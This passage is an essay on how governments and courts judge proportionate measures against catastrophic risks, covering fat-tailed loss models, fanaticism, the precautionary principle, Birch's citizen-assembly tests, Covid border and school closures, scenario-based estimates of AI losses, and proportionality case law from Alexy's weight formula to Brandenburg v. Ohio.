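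If scientists must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from past observations, their uncertainty about it fattens the tail. The probability that consumption halves m times then shrinks only about as fast as 1/m^(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k is the strength of what the scientists knew beforehand. If n + k is 10, twenty halvings are about a thousand times less likely than ten, but they make an extra unit of consumption about a million times more valuable. The value keeps growing faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value is infinite. More observations postpone the point at which value starts to outgrow probability, but never prevent it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

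Applying the theorem to the inequality in the first section would give an infinite expected benefit to any measure that reduces the tail risk. No loss of money, liberty or innovation could outweigh that benefit, so a government could justify a mild carbon tax and a police state equally well.

Weitzman does not believe that losses can be infinite, because consumption cannot fall below the level at which everyone dies. He therefore adds a floor to the model, derived from λ, the value that society places on its own survival. With η at 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. If λ is 100 times a person's annual consumption, in line with ordinary estimates of the value of a statistical life, the floor is about 1%. If λ is 1,000, because civilisation is worth more than that, the floor is about 0.1%. An extra unit of consumption at the floor is worth about 10,000 times its present value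 in the first case and a million times in the second. The floor makes the loss finite, but its size depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure. Modellers who cut off the tail have the same problem, because their results depend on where they cut.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that Weitzman's theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that people would pay almost anything to avoid zero consumption. Suppose a government could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Anyone with the preferences Weitzman assumes would pay, even if the chance of the asteroid hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

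The total is infinite only if the tail is also fat enough. Nordhaus studied how quickly economic collapses become rarer with depth, using data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Suppose the chance of falling below a fraction c of former income is proportional to c^a. If a is 3, each further halving of income is eight times rarer. With η at 2, it makes an extra unit only four times as valuable, so the total stays finite. Most of the estimates of a were around 4, but the estimate for collapses of more than 70% was 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75. The total becomes infinite once η reaches a, so by that estimate an η of 2 is only slightly below the threshold. (Nordhaus puts the threshold at a + 1, but this treats the estimated exponent as describing the probability density instead of the chance of a fall at least that deep.) National collapses are also a doubtful guide to global ones,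 since a ruined country can still trade with others or receive aid.

Nordhaus also notes that the dismal theorem does not include any policy, which is probably his most useful point for judging proportionality. If no defence could stop the largest asteroids, they would have no bearing on which defence to buy, even if they dominated the expected loss. Nordhaus suggests checking whether a decision changes as planners consider rarer events. They might decide how far from a fault people may build by considering earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, then once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. If the answer stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the rest of the tail. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the calculation has no stable answer.

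Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) had already answered an earlier version of these objections, made in Nordhaus's *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). Weitzman replied that conventional climate models are fragile too. They usually assume that damage rises with roughly the square of the temperature, for which there is no evidence at high temperatures, and other plausible formulas imply much deeper cuts in emissions without any infinities. Weitzman never claimed that the theorem applies to every danger. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so n is high. Countless mutations have already undergone natural selection, which gives some reason to expect that genetically modified crops won't overrun the wild, so k is high. Weitzman thought that neither n nor k was high for climate change.

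### Fanaticism

A tiny chance of disaster can also dominate a calculation that has no fat tail, if the loss is large enough. Philosophers call decision-makers fanatical if they would accept any certain loss to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of disaster, provided the disaster were bad enough. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that a future interstellar civilisation could support 10^52 lives. If that estimate has even a 1% chance of being right, lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 10^40 saves ten billion lives in expectation, more than everyone now alive. A government that reasoned like this would drop a clean-air programme that was almost certain to save thousands of people and fund any research that might conceivably stop a terrorist from ending humanity. Anyone could also veto an activity just by suggesting that it might cause extinction,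 a trick known as Pascal's mugging.

This reasoning is hard to reject consistently. Suppose a government can save 1,000 people for certain. It would surely prefer a 99% chance of saving 10,000, and would prefer a 98% chance of saving 100,000 to that. If each step multiplies the number saved by ten and the probability by 0.99, then after 2,000 steps the government has a chance of about two in a billion of saving an astronomical number of people, and will almost certainly save nobody. Beckstead and Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* describes three possible responses. The government can accept the final gamble, refuse some step that offers a vast gain for very little extra risk, or deny that the last gamble must be better than the first if each one is better than the one before.

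The simplest defence is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero. According to Phillips-Robins, the U.S. Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies do this. But Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues that people who reject fanaticism must either rank structurally identical gambles inconsistently or make choices that depend on minute differences in probability. With a cut-off of one in a million, a government might spend heavily on a danger with a chance of 1.1 in a million and nothing on an equally severe one with a chance of 0.9 in a million. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper adds that decision-makers would sometimes need arbitrarily precise probabilities. This is awkward because cut-offs appeal most to people who think the probabilities are unknown.

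A government could instead cap the badness it assigns to any outcome. A disaster a million times larger than another would then not count a million times as much, so a tiny chance of it could no longer outweigh everything else. But somebody has to choose the cap, which brings back the problem of λ. If the cap applies to the total value of the world, the importance of saving lives today also depends on how many good lives there have already been, including, in Wilkinson's example, those in ancient Egypt.

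Phillips-Robins prefers scepticism about the claims themselves. A claim that a measure will save ten lives may well be right, but a claim that it will save billions is probably mistaken, and the chance that a claim is true can fall faster than the claimed benefit rises. This answers Pascal's mugger only for people whose prior beliefs have thin tails, and Weitzman argues that for some dangers nobody is entitled to such beliefs.

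Tarsney points out that most real choices involve small changes to probabilities that are not themselves tiny. A voter's candidate usually has a middling chance of winning, which one more vote raises slightly. Similarly, Shulman and Thornley's programme to prevent extinction would lower the ten-year risk from 1.85% to 1.75%, and both figures are above any plausible cut-off for treating a risk as zero. Tarsney proves that people who put a firm limit on what such small shifts are worth must give up one of three very plausible principles, such as the rule that preferences must not run in a circle. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) concludes that reason permits a range of attitudes between the extremes, but this doesn't tell a government which one to adopt. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that fanatics face the general difficulties as well, so there is little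 reason to abandon common sense about tiny chances.

Fanaticism is therefore a serious objection to a ban on particle colliders if the case for the ban rests on a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe. It is a much weaker objection to pandemic defences.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against grave threats before the evidence is conclusive. The weak form only bars governments from using incomplete science as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Governments adopted a rule of this kind at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The strong form makes precaution a duty. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, for example, calls on governments to take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on the people who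 want to pursue the activity.

Under maximin, a stricter decision rule, a regulator chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a hidden defect that harms millions. If the defect harmed two million people, the expected number of victims would be 20, yet a regulator who followed maximin would have to reject the drug. Maximin would not help the regulator choose in a pandemic, where the same worst outcome could happen under every option.

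John Rawls, the philosopher who made maximin famous, confined it to cases where nobody can trust the probabilities, the safe option is good enough that people care little about gaining more, and the alternatives could end in something intolerable. Approving the heart drug doesn't meet these conditions, because patients care a great deal about the gain, so the objection doesn't refute the limited rule. But most restrictions on medical research don't meet them either, so the rule seldom applies.

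Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who ran OIRA under Obama, accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids both taking a measure and not taking it. Research on new pathogens could start a pandemic, but a ban could leave the world without a vaccine for the next one. A regulator who applied the strong form to both dangers could neither allow the research nor ban it. Sunstein argues that people overlook this problem because they focus on some dangers and ignore others.

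Sunstein instead proposes a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. If the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign reliable probabilities, a government may buy a margin of safety, as a householder buys insurance, and in extreme cases may follow maximin. It must still count the costs and new dangers that the precaution creates, look for the cheapest effective means and consider who bears the burden.

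The philosopher Daniel Steel defends a broader principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). In Steel's account, a usable version must specify how bad the harm has to be, how much evidence for it is needed, and what precaution follows. The precaution is proportionate if it is consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also rule it out, and efficient if it is the least costly precaution that would work.

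A rule might say that governments should restrict any activity that could credibly kill a million people. Unscreened DNA synthesis plausibly meets that standard, but nobody has described a credible way for screening to kill a million people. Its main drawbacks are the expense and a little lost research. A government can therefore require screening without contradicting itself. If the rule covered any conceivable harm, it would both require and forbid screening, because one of the lost experiments might have led to a vital vaccine. Steel would treat that contradiction as a sign that the evidential standard is too low.

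This answers Sunstein when the evidence for catastrophe is much stronger on one side. When both sides meet the standard, as they may for pathogen research, Steel's conditions rule out a ban without showing that the research is safe. Raising the standard might leave only one side meeting it, but Phillips-Robins argues that nobody can set such a threshold sensibly without comparing probabilities, which the principle was meant to avoid. Efficiency favors the cheapest adequate precaution, but even that may cost far more than the protection is worth, and consistency excludes it only if the cost is itself catastrophic.

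### Birch's four tests

Birch also wants governments to take proportionate precautions against urgent, credible threats of grave harm, but adds a procedure for deciding which precautions qualify, partly because Birch distrusts cost-benefit analysis. Some people would prefer a guaranteed four years of healthy life to an even chance of ten years or none, although the gamble gives five years on average. Birch thinks either choice is reasonable and that experts have no authority to make it for everyone. Birch also doesn't believe there is a common unit for comparing lost schooling with lost lives.

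The four tests divide the work between experts and a randomly chosen assembly of citizens.

| Test | What experts supply | What citizens decide |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Whether the measure is compatible with human rights law | Whether it departs too far from shared moral values |
| Adequacy | How much each option would reduce the risk, and how confident they are | What level of risk is acceptable |
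| Reasonable necessity | What harms and costs each option imposes | Whether those burdens can be justified to the people who bear them |
| Consistency | What new dangers the measure creates, and where it breaks with precedent | Which danger takes priority, and whether the break is justified |

An adequate measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, reduces it as much as any permissible option could. Reasonable necessity, which resembles the courts' necessity stage, rules out adding measures to a package that is already adequate. In 2018, the European Union banned three neonicotinoid pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies. Banning all synthetic pesticides would have gone further than that threat seemed to require. Consistency includes Steel's condition and also rules out measures that work against each other. In the summer of 2020, for example, the British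 government subsidised restaurant meals while preparing for a second wave of Covid-19.

Birch proposes a standing pool of about 6,000 citizens, from which a government would draw an assembly of 150 to 300 in an emergency. The members would meet online, question scientists and discuss the evidence in small groups. They would vote first on whether the threat is grave, urgent and credible, and then on the possible responses. Ideally they would spend a day on each test, though in a crisis they might have to do everything in one day. Experts would use standard words for probabilities and state how confident they are.

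Birch also lets the standard of credibility fall as the stakes rise, so weak evidence may be enough when all of humanity is at risk. That could bring back the problem of Pascal's mugger, since someone who invents a larger catastrophe needs less evidence for it. Birch's insistence on substantial evidence gives some protection, but the assembly would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Borders and schools during Covid-19

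Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan closed their borders to foreigners on 19 or 20 March 2020. They also introduced hotel quarantine for returning citizens. In February, Britain's scientific advisers had called closing the borders "draconian". Birch considers the policy permissible in principle, because even the right to return to one's own country is not absolute. A closure might only postpone an epidemic, so it was adequate only if governments used the time to expand hospitals, testing and vaccination.

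Necessity is harder to settle. Early border closures seem to have kept the virus out, but there is less evidence that they help once it is spreading inside a country. Australia capped arrivals to match its supply of hotel rooms. It could perhaps have let some people isolate at home instead, depending partly on how far they could be trusted to stay there. Birch would leave that judgment to an assembly. On consistency, Birch notes that long closures can cause food shortages in countries that import much of their food.

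Britain closed its schools on 20 March 2020 for about three months. Government modellers expected this to cut R, the average number of people each infected person infects, by 10% to 20%. An epidemic grows if R is above 1, so closing schools would reverse its growth only if other measures had already brought R below about 1.1 to 1.25. The modellers could not say how likely that was, but they were almost certain that closures would not make the epidemic worse. In January 2021, with schools closed again, R was between 0.7 and 1.1. Government advisers thought that reopening would raise it by 10% to 50%, so R could then be anywhere from 0.77 to 1.65. Birch infers that, on the advisers' view, schools could not reopen even partially without giving up adequacy.

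Sarah Lewis and colleagues argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2021 that precaution favoured keeping schools open. They wrote that closures exposed children to isolation, mental illness and abuse, and could lower their future income and life expectancy. Their argument illustrates Sunstein's objection that the same principle can support opposite policies.

Birch thinks the objection would have been very strong against one influential plan to close schools for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. It is weaker against one or two closures, because a good recovery programme could limit the lost learning and income, though it could not undo abuse that had already happened. Birch says that if no policy can control both dangers, someone has to judge which is worse. The British government kept schools open in the lockdown of November 2020 but closed them in January 2021 as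 the Alpha variant spread. Birch suspects that an assembly would have accepted both of the actual closures and rejected indefinite ones, but knows of no country that asked an assembly.

### Where Birch and Phillips-Robins would disagree

Phillips-Robins wants agencies to quantify catastrophic risks and add a written justification, since doing nothing is also a bet. Critics reply that some probability estimates are worthless. The philosopher Jon Elster gives the example of asking a political scientist how likely Norway is to be a democracy in the year 3000. Phillips-Robins answers that intuitive rules such as the precautionary principle suffer from the same biases as estimates, and that analysts can at least improve their estimates as they learn more.

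The two approaches overlap more than this suggests. Birch would give an assembly any existing cost-benefit studies, and Phillips-Robins does not want officials to rely on numbers alone. But they could still recommend different policies.

Suppose citizens decided that the European funding condition described in the first section made the risk from synthetic DNA acceptable. Compulsory screening would then go beyond what was reasonably necessary, so Birch's tests would exclude it. On RAND's figures, however, it returns about six euros for each extra euro spent, so an agency that followed Phillips-Robins would adopt it. Birch's tests can also require more than a cost-benefit analysis would. If nothing permissible makes a risk acceptable, Birch's definition of adequacy requires the greatest available reduction, even if the last part of it costs far more than it is worth. Birch could answer that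 citizens who knew the cost would accept more risk, but they would then be weighing costs against benefits when they decided how much risk was acceptable.

School closures show a disagreement about values. An analyst could convert the children's losses and the lives saved into money and recommend whichever policy had the larger net benefit. Birch thinks this calculation could miss an injustice, since children would be making long-lasting sacrifices for older people. An assembly might keep schools open for that reason, even if closing them had the larger net benefit. And if a measure violated an absolute right, Birch would exclude it before comparing costs and benefits.

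### Estimating losses from AI without a record

An agency that follows Phillips-Robins's advice needs numbers, but advanced AI has no record of catastrophic losses to draw on, and analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method based on terrorism insurance. The U.S. government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the time of day and wind direction specified.

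For AI, an agency or other body would write a similarly detailed story. One of the paper's examples is an attack on the New York subway using a nerve agent that an AI model helped design. Underwriters, the insurance specialists who price risks, would estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost. The agency would combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and write another story. Suppose the underwriters gave one scenario a 1-in-200 annual chance of causing $100 billion in losses and another a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion. The expected losses would be $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, or $2.5 billion in total. A regulator could then ask how much of that total a proposed restriction would prevent.

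Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent and studying several kinds of danger in parallel. They expect the exercise to correct complacency, because people tend to assume that nothing will be worse than what has already happened. It could also correct alarm, because a vaguely feared disaster may look much less likely once someone has to spell out each step leading to it.

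The terrorism exercise asks insurers mainly for losses, while the AI version would also need probabilities. These are the hardest numbers to estimate, and they remain a matter of judgment because there are no past cases to check them against. The total also omits dangers that nobody has imagined. The mathematical model assumes that the average loss per event is finite and that the losses have a moment-generating function, which rules out a fat tail by Weitzman's definition. If losses from AI do have a fat tail, the total will depend heavily on how severe a disaster the writers were willing to describe.

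## How do courts decide whether a restriction on rights is proportionate?

Courts in much of the world apply the proportionality test when someone challenges a protective measure for restricting a right. The government must show that the measure has a legitimate aim and helps to achieve it, that no less restrictive measure would work as well, and that the protection is important enough to justify the restriction. German judges developed the test, and over the past fifty years courts across Europe and in countries such as Canada, Israel and South Africa have adopted it. American courts mostly use other rules, one of which comes close to multiplying a loss by its probability, though courts seldom see loss estimates like the underwriters'.

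### Absolute and qualified rights

The test applies only to rights that a government may restrict. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the qualified rights include privacy, free expression and free assembly, and any restriction must be necessary in a democratic society. The ban on torture is absolute and holds even in wartime. The right to liberty lies in between, because the Convention lists the grounds on which a state may detain people. A state that wants to go further must formally suspend the right, which it may do only in a war or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires.

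In *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered whether a tribunal hearing terrorism suspects' appeals could rely on statements that foreign officials had extracted by torture without British involvement. The Court of Appeal had allowed it, but the Lords reversed that decision, as ICLR's *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* records. Their ruling did not depend on how many lives the statements might save, though they accepted that the police could act on such a statement to find a bomb.

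In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere objects, even if they were going to die anyway. But the court left open whether a state might demand such a sacrifice if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself.

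An absolute right could stop a government from preventing a catastrophe. The usual defence of absolute rights is that officials who are allowed to torture when enough lives are at stake will soon persuade themselves that the threat is that serious.

### The four stages

The government first names a legitimate aim. The evidence for it comes mostly from the text of the law, ministers' statements and parliamentary debates. Preventing terrorism or disease always qualifies, so a measure against catastrophe should fail at this step only if the government's real purpose is something else, such as silencing its opponents.

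To be suitable, a measure must contribute to its aim, but it need not achieve it completely. In the basic inequality, this means that p₁ must be lower than p₀ by any amount. Governments try to prove this causal effect with statistics, expert testimony and experience from other countries.

At the necessity stage, a measure fails if a milder one would protect people equally well, so judges need evidence about how the alternatives work. A milder measure that protects people less, like the European funding condition for DNA orders, does not count as an alternative. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy explains in *Principios formales* (2014) that suitability and necessity only rule out burdens that a government could have avoided.

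Judges weigh the unavoidable harms at the last stage, called balancing. They need to know how deeply the measure intrudes on people's lives, how bad the danger is and how good the evidence is for both. The more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. Critics say that nobody can weigh these things rationally, and Alexy devised a formula to show that judges can.

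### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy's *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) sets out the calculation. With slightly different letters, it is

(S₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (S₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the restricted right and the bottom line the interest that the measure protects. S₁ is the seriousness of the intrusion, and S₂ is the seriousness of the harm if the government does not intrude. Each is 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). A is the abstract weight of the right or interest (its general importance apart from the case), on the same scale. R is the reliability of the assumptions on each side. It is 1 if they are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible, and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. The measure fails if the result is above 1 and passes if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, the legislature may decide.

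Suppose a law lets the police read everybody's messages to prevent attacks with engineered viruses. The intrusion is serious and certain, which gives 4 × 1 = 4. The danger is grave, but the claim that reading messages would avert it is only plausible, which gives 4 × 1/2 = 2. If the abstract weights are equal, they cancel out, so the result is 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and the law fails. The table gives the results for other combinations when the danger is grave, the intrusion is certain and the abstract weights are equal.

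| Intrusion | Reliable protection (4) | Plausible protection (2) | Not evidently false (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1/4, passes | 1/2, passes | 1, tie |
| Moderate (2) | 1/2, passes | 1, tie | 2, fails |
| Serious (4) | 1, tie | 2, fails | 4, fails |

When an intrusion is serious, the government can get no better than a tie here, even with excellent evidence. This follows from a second rule of Alexy's, that a heavier intrusion needs more certain premises. Birch lets the standard of evidence fall as the danger grows, so the two rules have opposite effects on that standard when a drastic measure is meant to prevent an extreme danger.

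Alexy uses the formula to reconstruct a German judgment that upheld the criminal ban on cannabis. The judges found the legislature's factual assumptions "maintainable", which corresponds to the middle grade of reliability. Even if the danger to public health was grave, this grade limited the value on the public health side of the formula to 2. Since the court upheld the ban, it must have considered the loss of liberty moderate at most. People who faced prison for possession might disagree, and the formula at least makes clear which judgment they should challenge.

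Abstract weights can also change the outcome. Alexy thinks life weighs more than the general freedom to do as one likes. If judges gave life a weight of 4 and privacy a weight of 2, the law on reading messages would score 8 ÷ 8 = 1, and the legislature could keep it.

Alexy's weight formula has no separate term for probability. Its reliability term, R, measures how well the evidence supports a claim, so if physicists are certain that an accident has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening, that premise is fully reliable. Judges would have to account for the low probability by grading the danger as light, and they have no rule for doing so. In 2014 Alexy divided R into the reliability of the facts and the reliability of the value judgments. A claim with the lowest grade on both now counts for only a sixteenth of its full weight, but R still measures how much people know rather than how likely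 the harm is.

### A scale that stops at 4

On Alexy's scale, the London bombings of 7 July 2005 and human extinction are both serious harms and both score 4, although the bombers killed 52 people and extinction would kill about 150 million times as many. If the evidence is equally good, a measure that is disproportionate for preventing one is therefore also disproportionate for preventing the other.

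Alexy also describes a finer scale, which splits each grade into three and assigns values that double at each step, from 1 to 256. Suppose that reading everybody's messages gets 64, the lowest of the three serious grades, and that extinction gets 256. If the protection is plausible, the law scores 64 ÷ (256 × 1/2) = 1/2 and passes. If the threat were a bombing graded 64, the law would still score 2 and fail. Alexy doubts that judges could use an even finer scale, because they have to give reasons for each grade and nobody can explain what "seriously slightly moderate" means.

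A low maximum score for severity prevents a government from winning a case just by describing a bigger disaster. Pascal's mugger would get a 4 for the severity of the threat and at most 1/4 for reliability, so even the most extreme threat could justify no more than a light intrusion. Judges have little means of checking a claim that billions of people might die, and a government that badly wants a new power has a strong incentive to make one.

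The ceiling does more harm when the danger has no precedent. A government can study ordinary terrorism until its evidence is reliable, and a serious intrusion that would have failed the proportionality test then reaches a tie. It may not get such evidence about an engineered pandemic, or about the harm that an order against an AI model is meant to prevent, until it is too late.

One remedy is for judges to add a grade worth 8 for catastrophes, since Alexy's theory allows more than three grades as long as there are not too many. The law on reading messages would then score 4 ÷ (8 × 1/2) = 1, and the legislature could decide. The government would gain nothing by imagining an even higher death toll. This seems better than treating extinction like a bombing or letting its size outweigh everything else, though judges would have to control which risks count as catastrophes.

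### Belmarsh: detention without trial

Three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British Parliament allowed the home secretary to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without charge on suspicion of terrorism. The government could not deport many of these suspects because the absolute ban on torture also forbids returning people to countries where they risk it, so it suspended part of their right to liberty. International Crimes Database's *A v. Secretary of State for the Home Department (No. 1)* describes the nine men who challenged the power, whom the government linked to terrorist organisations and held in Belmarsh prison. Most of them had been detained for nearly three years by the time the House of Lords ruled in December 2004, according to Law Gazette's *The incompatibility of indefinite detention*.

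The Lords had to decide whether an emergency threatened the life of the nation, and whether that emergency strictly required detention without trial. Most of them accepted the government's view of the emergency, and Lord Bingham, the senior judge, considered the question largely a political judgment. Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He accepted that terrorists might kill many people, but he thought the nation would survive them and that the real threat to its life came from laws like the one allowing such detention.

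The government lost on the second issue, largely because of its own conduct. It admitted that some British citizens were also dangerous, yet it managed that danger without detaining them. It therefore needed to explain why the same milder methods were not adequate for foreign suspects. It also allowed the detainees to leave for any country that would take them, and two had already gone, one to Morocco and one to France. That was hard to reconcile with the claim that they were too dangerous to be released.

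Eight of the nine judges ruled against the government. They found the power disproportionate and discriminatory, without estimating the probability of an attack or assigning a value to liberty. They could not strike down an Act of Parliament, so they declared it incompatible with the Convention and left Parliament to respond. In March 2005 Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews and electronic tags on both British and foreign suspects.

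The London bombings came four months later. Three of the four bombers were born in Britain, so the detention power that the Lords condemned would not have covered them. This supports the judges' view that a law aimed only at foreigners did not fit the danger, but it does not show that detention was useless against the men it did cover.

### Keeping everyone's communications data

The measure in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Rights Ireland Ltd v Minister for Communications, Marine and Natural Resources* (2014) affected far more people but intruded less on each of them. A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep, for between six months and two years, records of who contacted whom, when and from where. The records did not include the content of the communications. An Irish campaign group challenged the directive, as did a regional government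 and more than 11,000 people in Austria.

The Court of Justice accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. But the Data Retention Directive covered people with no link to crime, even an indirect one. It set no objective limits on which officials could see the data, did not require a court to approve their requests in advance, and contained too few safeguards against abuse. The court held that the directive interfered with the rights of "practically the entire European population", as quoted in PILA's *Litigation success for Irish NGO* (2014). It declared the directive invalid mainly because the interference went beyond what was strictly necessary, according to its press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014).

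TJ McIntyre of Digital Rights Ireland took this to mean that untargeted monitoring of a whole population was unacceptable in a democracy. Several governments worried that they had lost a tool they needed, and kept or defended similar national laws. Cases from Britain, France and Belgium gave the court a chance to clarify its position in October 2020. The best known is *La Quadrature du Net*, named after a French digital-rights group.

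The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains that governments still may not order companies to keep everybody's traffic and location data as a routine precaution, or to pass all of it to the intelligence services. But the court allowed several narrower powers and one broad power for emergencies.

| What the government may order | For what purpose | Main conditions |
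|---|---|---|
| Keeping everybody's traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | A limited but renewable period; binding review by a court or independent body |
| Keeping such data for certain groups or places | Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Objective, non-discriminatory criteria; a limited period |
| Keeping everybody's IP addresses, which identify internet connections | Serious crime and national security | A limited period |
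| Keeping records of users' civil identity | Crime in general | No fixed time limit |
| Collecting data in real time | Terrorism | Valid suspicion of the person; prior review, or prompt review in urgent cases |

The court thus distinguishes between kinds of danger, which Alexy's three grades do not. A threat to national security can justify collecting data about everyone, but serious crime cannot. More revealing data requires a stronger purpose. A government that feared an engineered pandemic could perhaps use the emergency power, but it would need evidence of a genuine and foreseeable threat, and a forecast of a 1% chance might not be enough.

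Governments can stretch the emergency power because the threat of terrorism never quite goes away. France's highest administrative court accepted in 2021 that the country faced a serious threat. The government ordered companies to keep everybody's connection data for a year, then issued another order in 2022. Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, criticises the French court's reading of the judgment and stresses that judges can still examine whether a government is entitled to the national security exception. In 2024 the EU court also allowed a French agency to use stored IP addresses to identify people suspected of illegal downloading, provided that strict separation of the data prevented officials from piecing together their private lives. Copyright infringement is much less serious than terrorism, but an IP address by itself reveals much less than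 a record of someone's movements.

### The gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability

American judges have at times come much closer to calculating expected loss. In 1948 a federal grand jury indicted the leaders of the American Communist Party for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government and to organise a party that would advocate it. Prosecutors did not accuse them of violence or of attempting a revolution. After nine months, a trial jury convicted them all, and all but one received five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

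Under earlier cases, the government could punish speech only if it created a "clear and present danger" of a serious evil. According to vLex's *Dennis v. United States*, the government had presented no evidence that the defendants had created a present danger of revolution. The appeals judge, Learned Hand, therefore restated the rule so that courts would ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies as much restriction of speech as is necessary to avoid the danger. Hand had used a similar calculation in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, where an owner was negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

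In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted Hand's formula, which discounts the gravity of a harm by its improbability, and upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson's opinion cited the Communist Party's strict discipline, uprisings in other countries and tense relations with Communist states. Vinson wrote that the government did not have to wait until the plans were laid and the rebels were awaiting the signal. But the court hardly applied the discount for improbability. Vinson refused to make the probability of success the criterion, because he thought even a hopeless rebellion would do enough damage to justify preventing it.

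Hand's formula also assumes that the restriction works, whereas the basic inequality counts only the fall in risk, p₀ − p₁. Justice Robert Jackson, who voted to uphold the convictions, thought that this fall would be small. He had little faith that the convictions would stop the movement in the long run, and wrote that "Communism will not go to jail with these Communists."

Unlike Alexy's scale, the formula sets no upper limit on the weight of a harm. Posner puts the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of it counts as a $600 million loss. A larger loss would justify the same restriction at an even smaller probability. Courts could then imprison speakers for what their ideas might conceivably lead to, which would bring the fanaticism that troubles philosophers into criminal law.

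The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) ruled out most uses of that approach. Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm, where twelve hooded figures, some armed, burned a cross. He said that there might have to be "some revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform.

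The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Teaching that violence may be morally necessary is different from preparing a group to commit it, and the Ohio law punished both. The court overruled a 1927 decision that had upheld a similar law in California. It left *Dennis* in place by interpreting it as consistent with the new rule. That reading is generous, because *Dennis* had said the government need not wait until an attempted overthrow was imminent.

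The court's short opinion barely explains why the danger must be imminent. Justice William Douglas, who had dissented in *Dennis*, gave a reason in a separate opinion. He wrote that in the cases where judges had found a sufficient danger, the threats were "often loud but always puny", and nervous judges had made them seem serious. Under an imminence rule, judges assess the next few hours or days, which they can do far better than they can assess the distant future.

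### What imminence does to slow dangers

Jackson had warned in 1951 that such a rule would protect a conspiracy during its "period of incubation" and let the government act only when it was too late. He did not think Hand's formula would solve the problem, because judges would have to predict the course of world politics, and their answers would reflect only their own political preferences. He preferred to keep the danger test for cases like a hot-headed speech on a street corner, and to judge the Communist leaders under ordinary conspiracy law.

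An imminence rule is poorly suited to catastrophic dangers. Shulman and Thornley estimate a risk of 1.85% per decade, which is about 1 in 200,000 on any given day, so on almost every day before the catastrophe nobody could call it imminent. An engineered virus might not become an imminent threat until somebody had made it, or perhaps until it was spreading. If a danger has never occurred before, nobody knows how long it is safe to wait before acting.

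However, *Brandenburg* limits only the punishment of advocacy, so it does not stop a government from inspecting laboratories, screening DNA orders or prosecuting people who agree to build a weapon. It protects someone who argues that humanity ought to die out and that others should one day bring this about. This protection probably reduces safety only slightly, because the state can still intervene when somebody starts to gather the means to do it, and other people can argue back in the meantime. Publishing a method for making a deadly virus is a harder case, because the author may not be urging anyone to do anything, and neither argument nor a later arrest can withdraw the method once it is public.

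An imminence rule would be much more dangerous if courts extended it from advocacy to physical activities. It would rule out most of the measures that Shulman and Thornley want, because these must be in place long before any attack. The European requirement that a threat be "present or foreseeable" leaves more room for early action, but it also gives judges a vaguer standard to enforce, as the repeated French orders suggest.

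### Does balancing dissolve rights?

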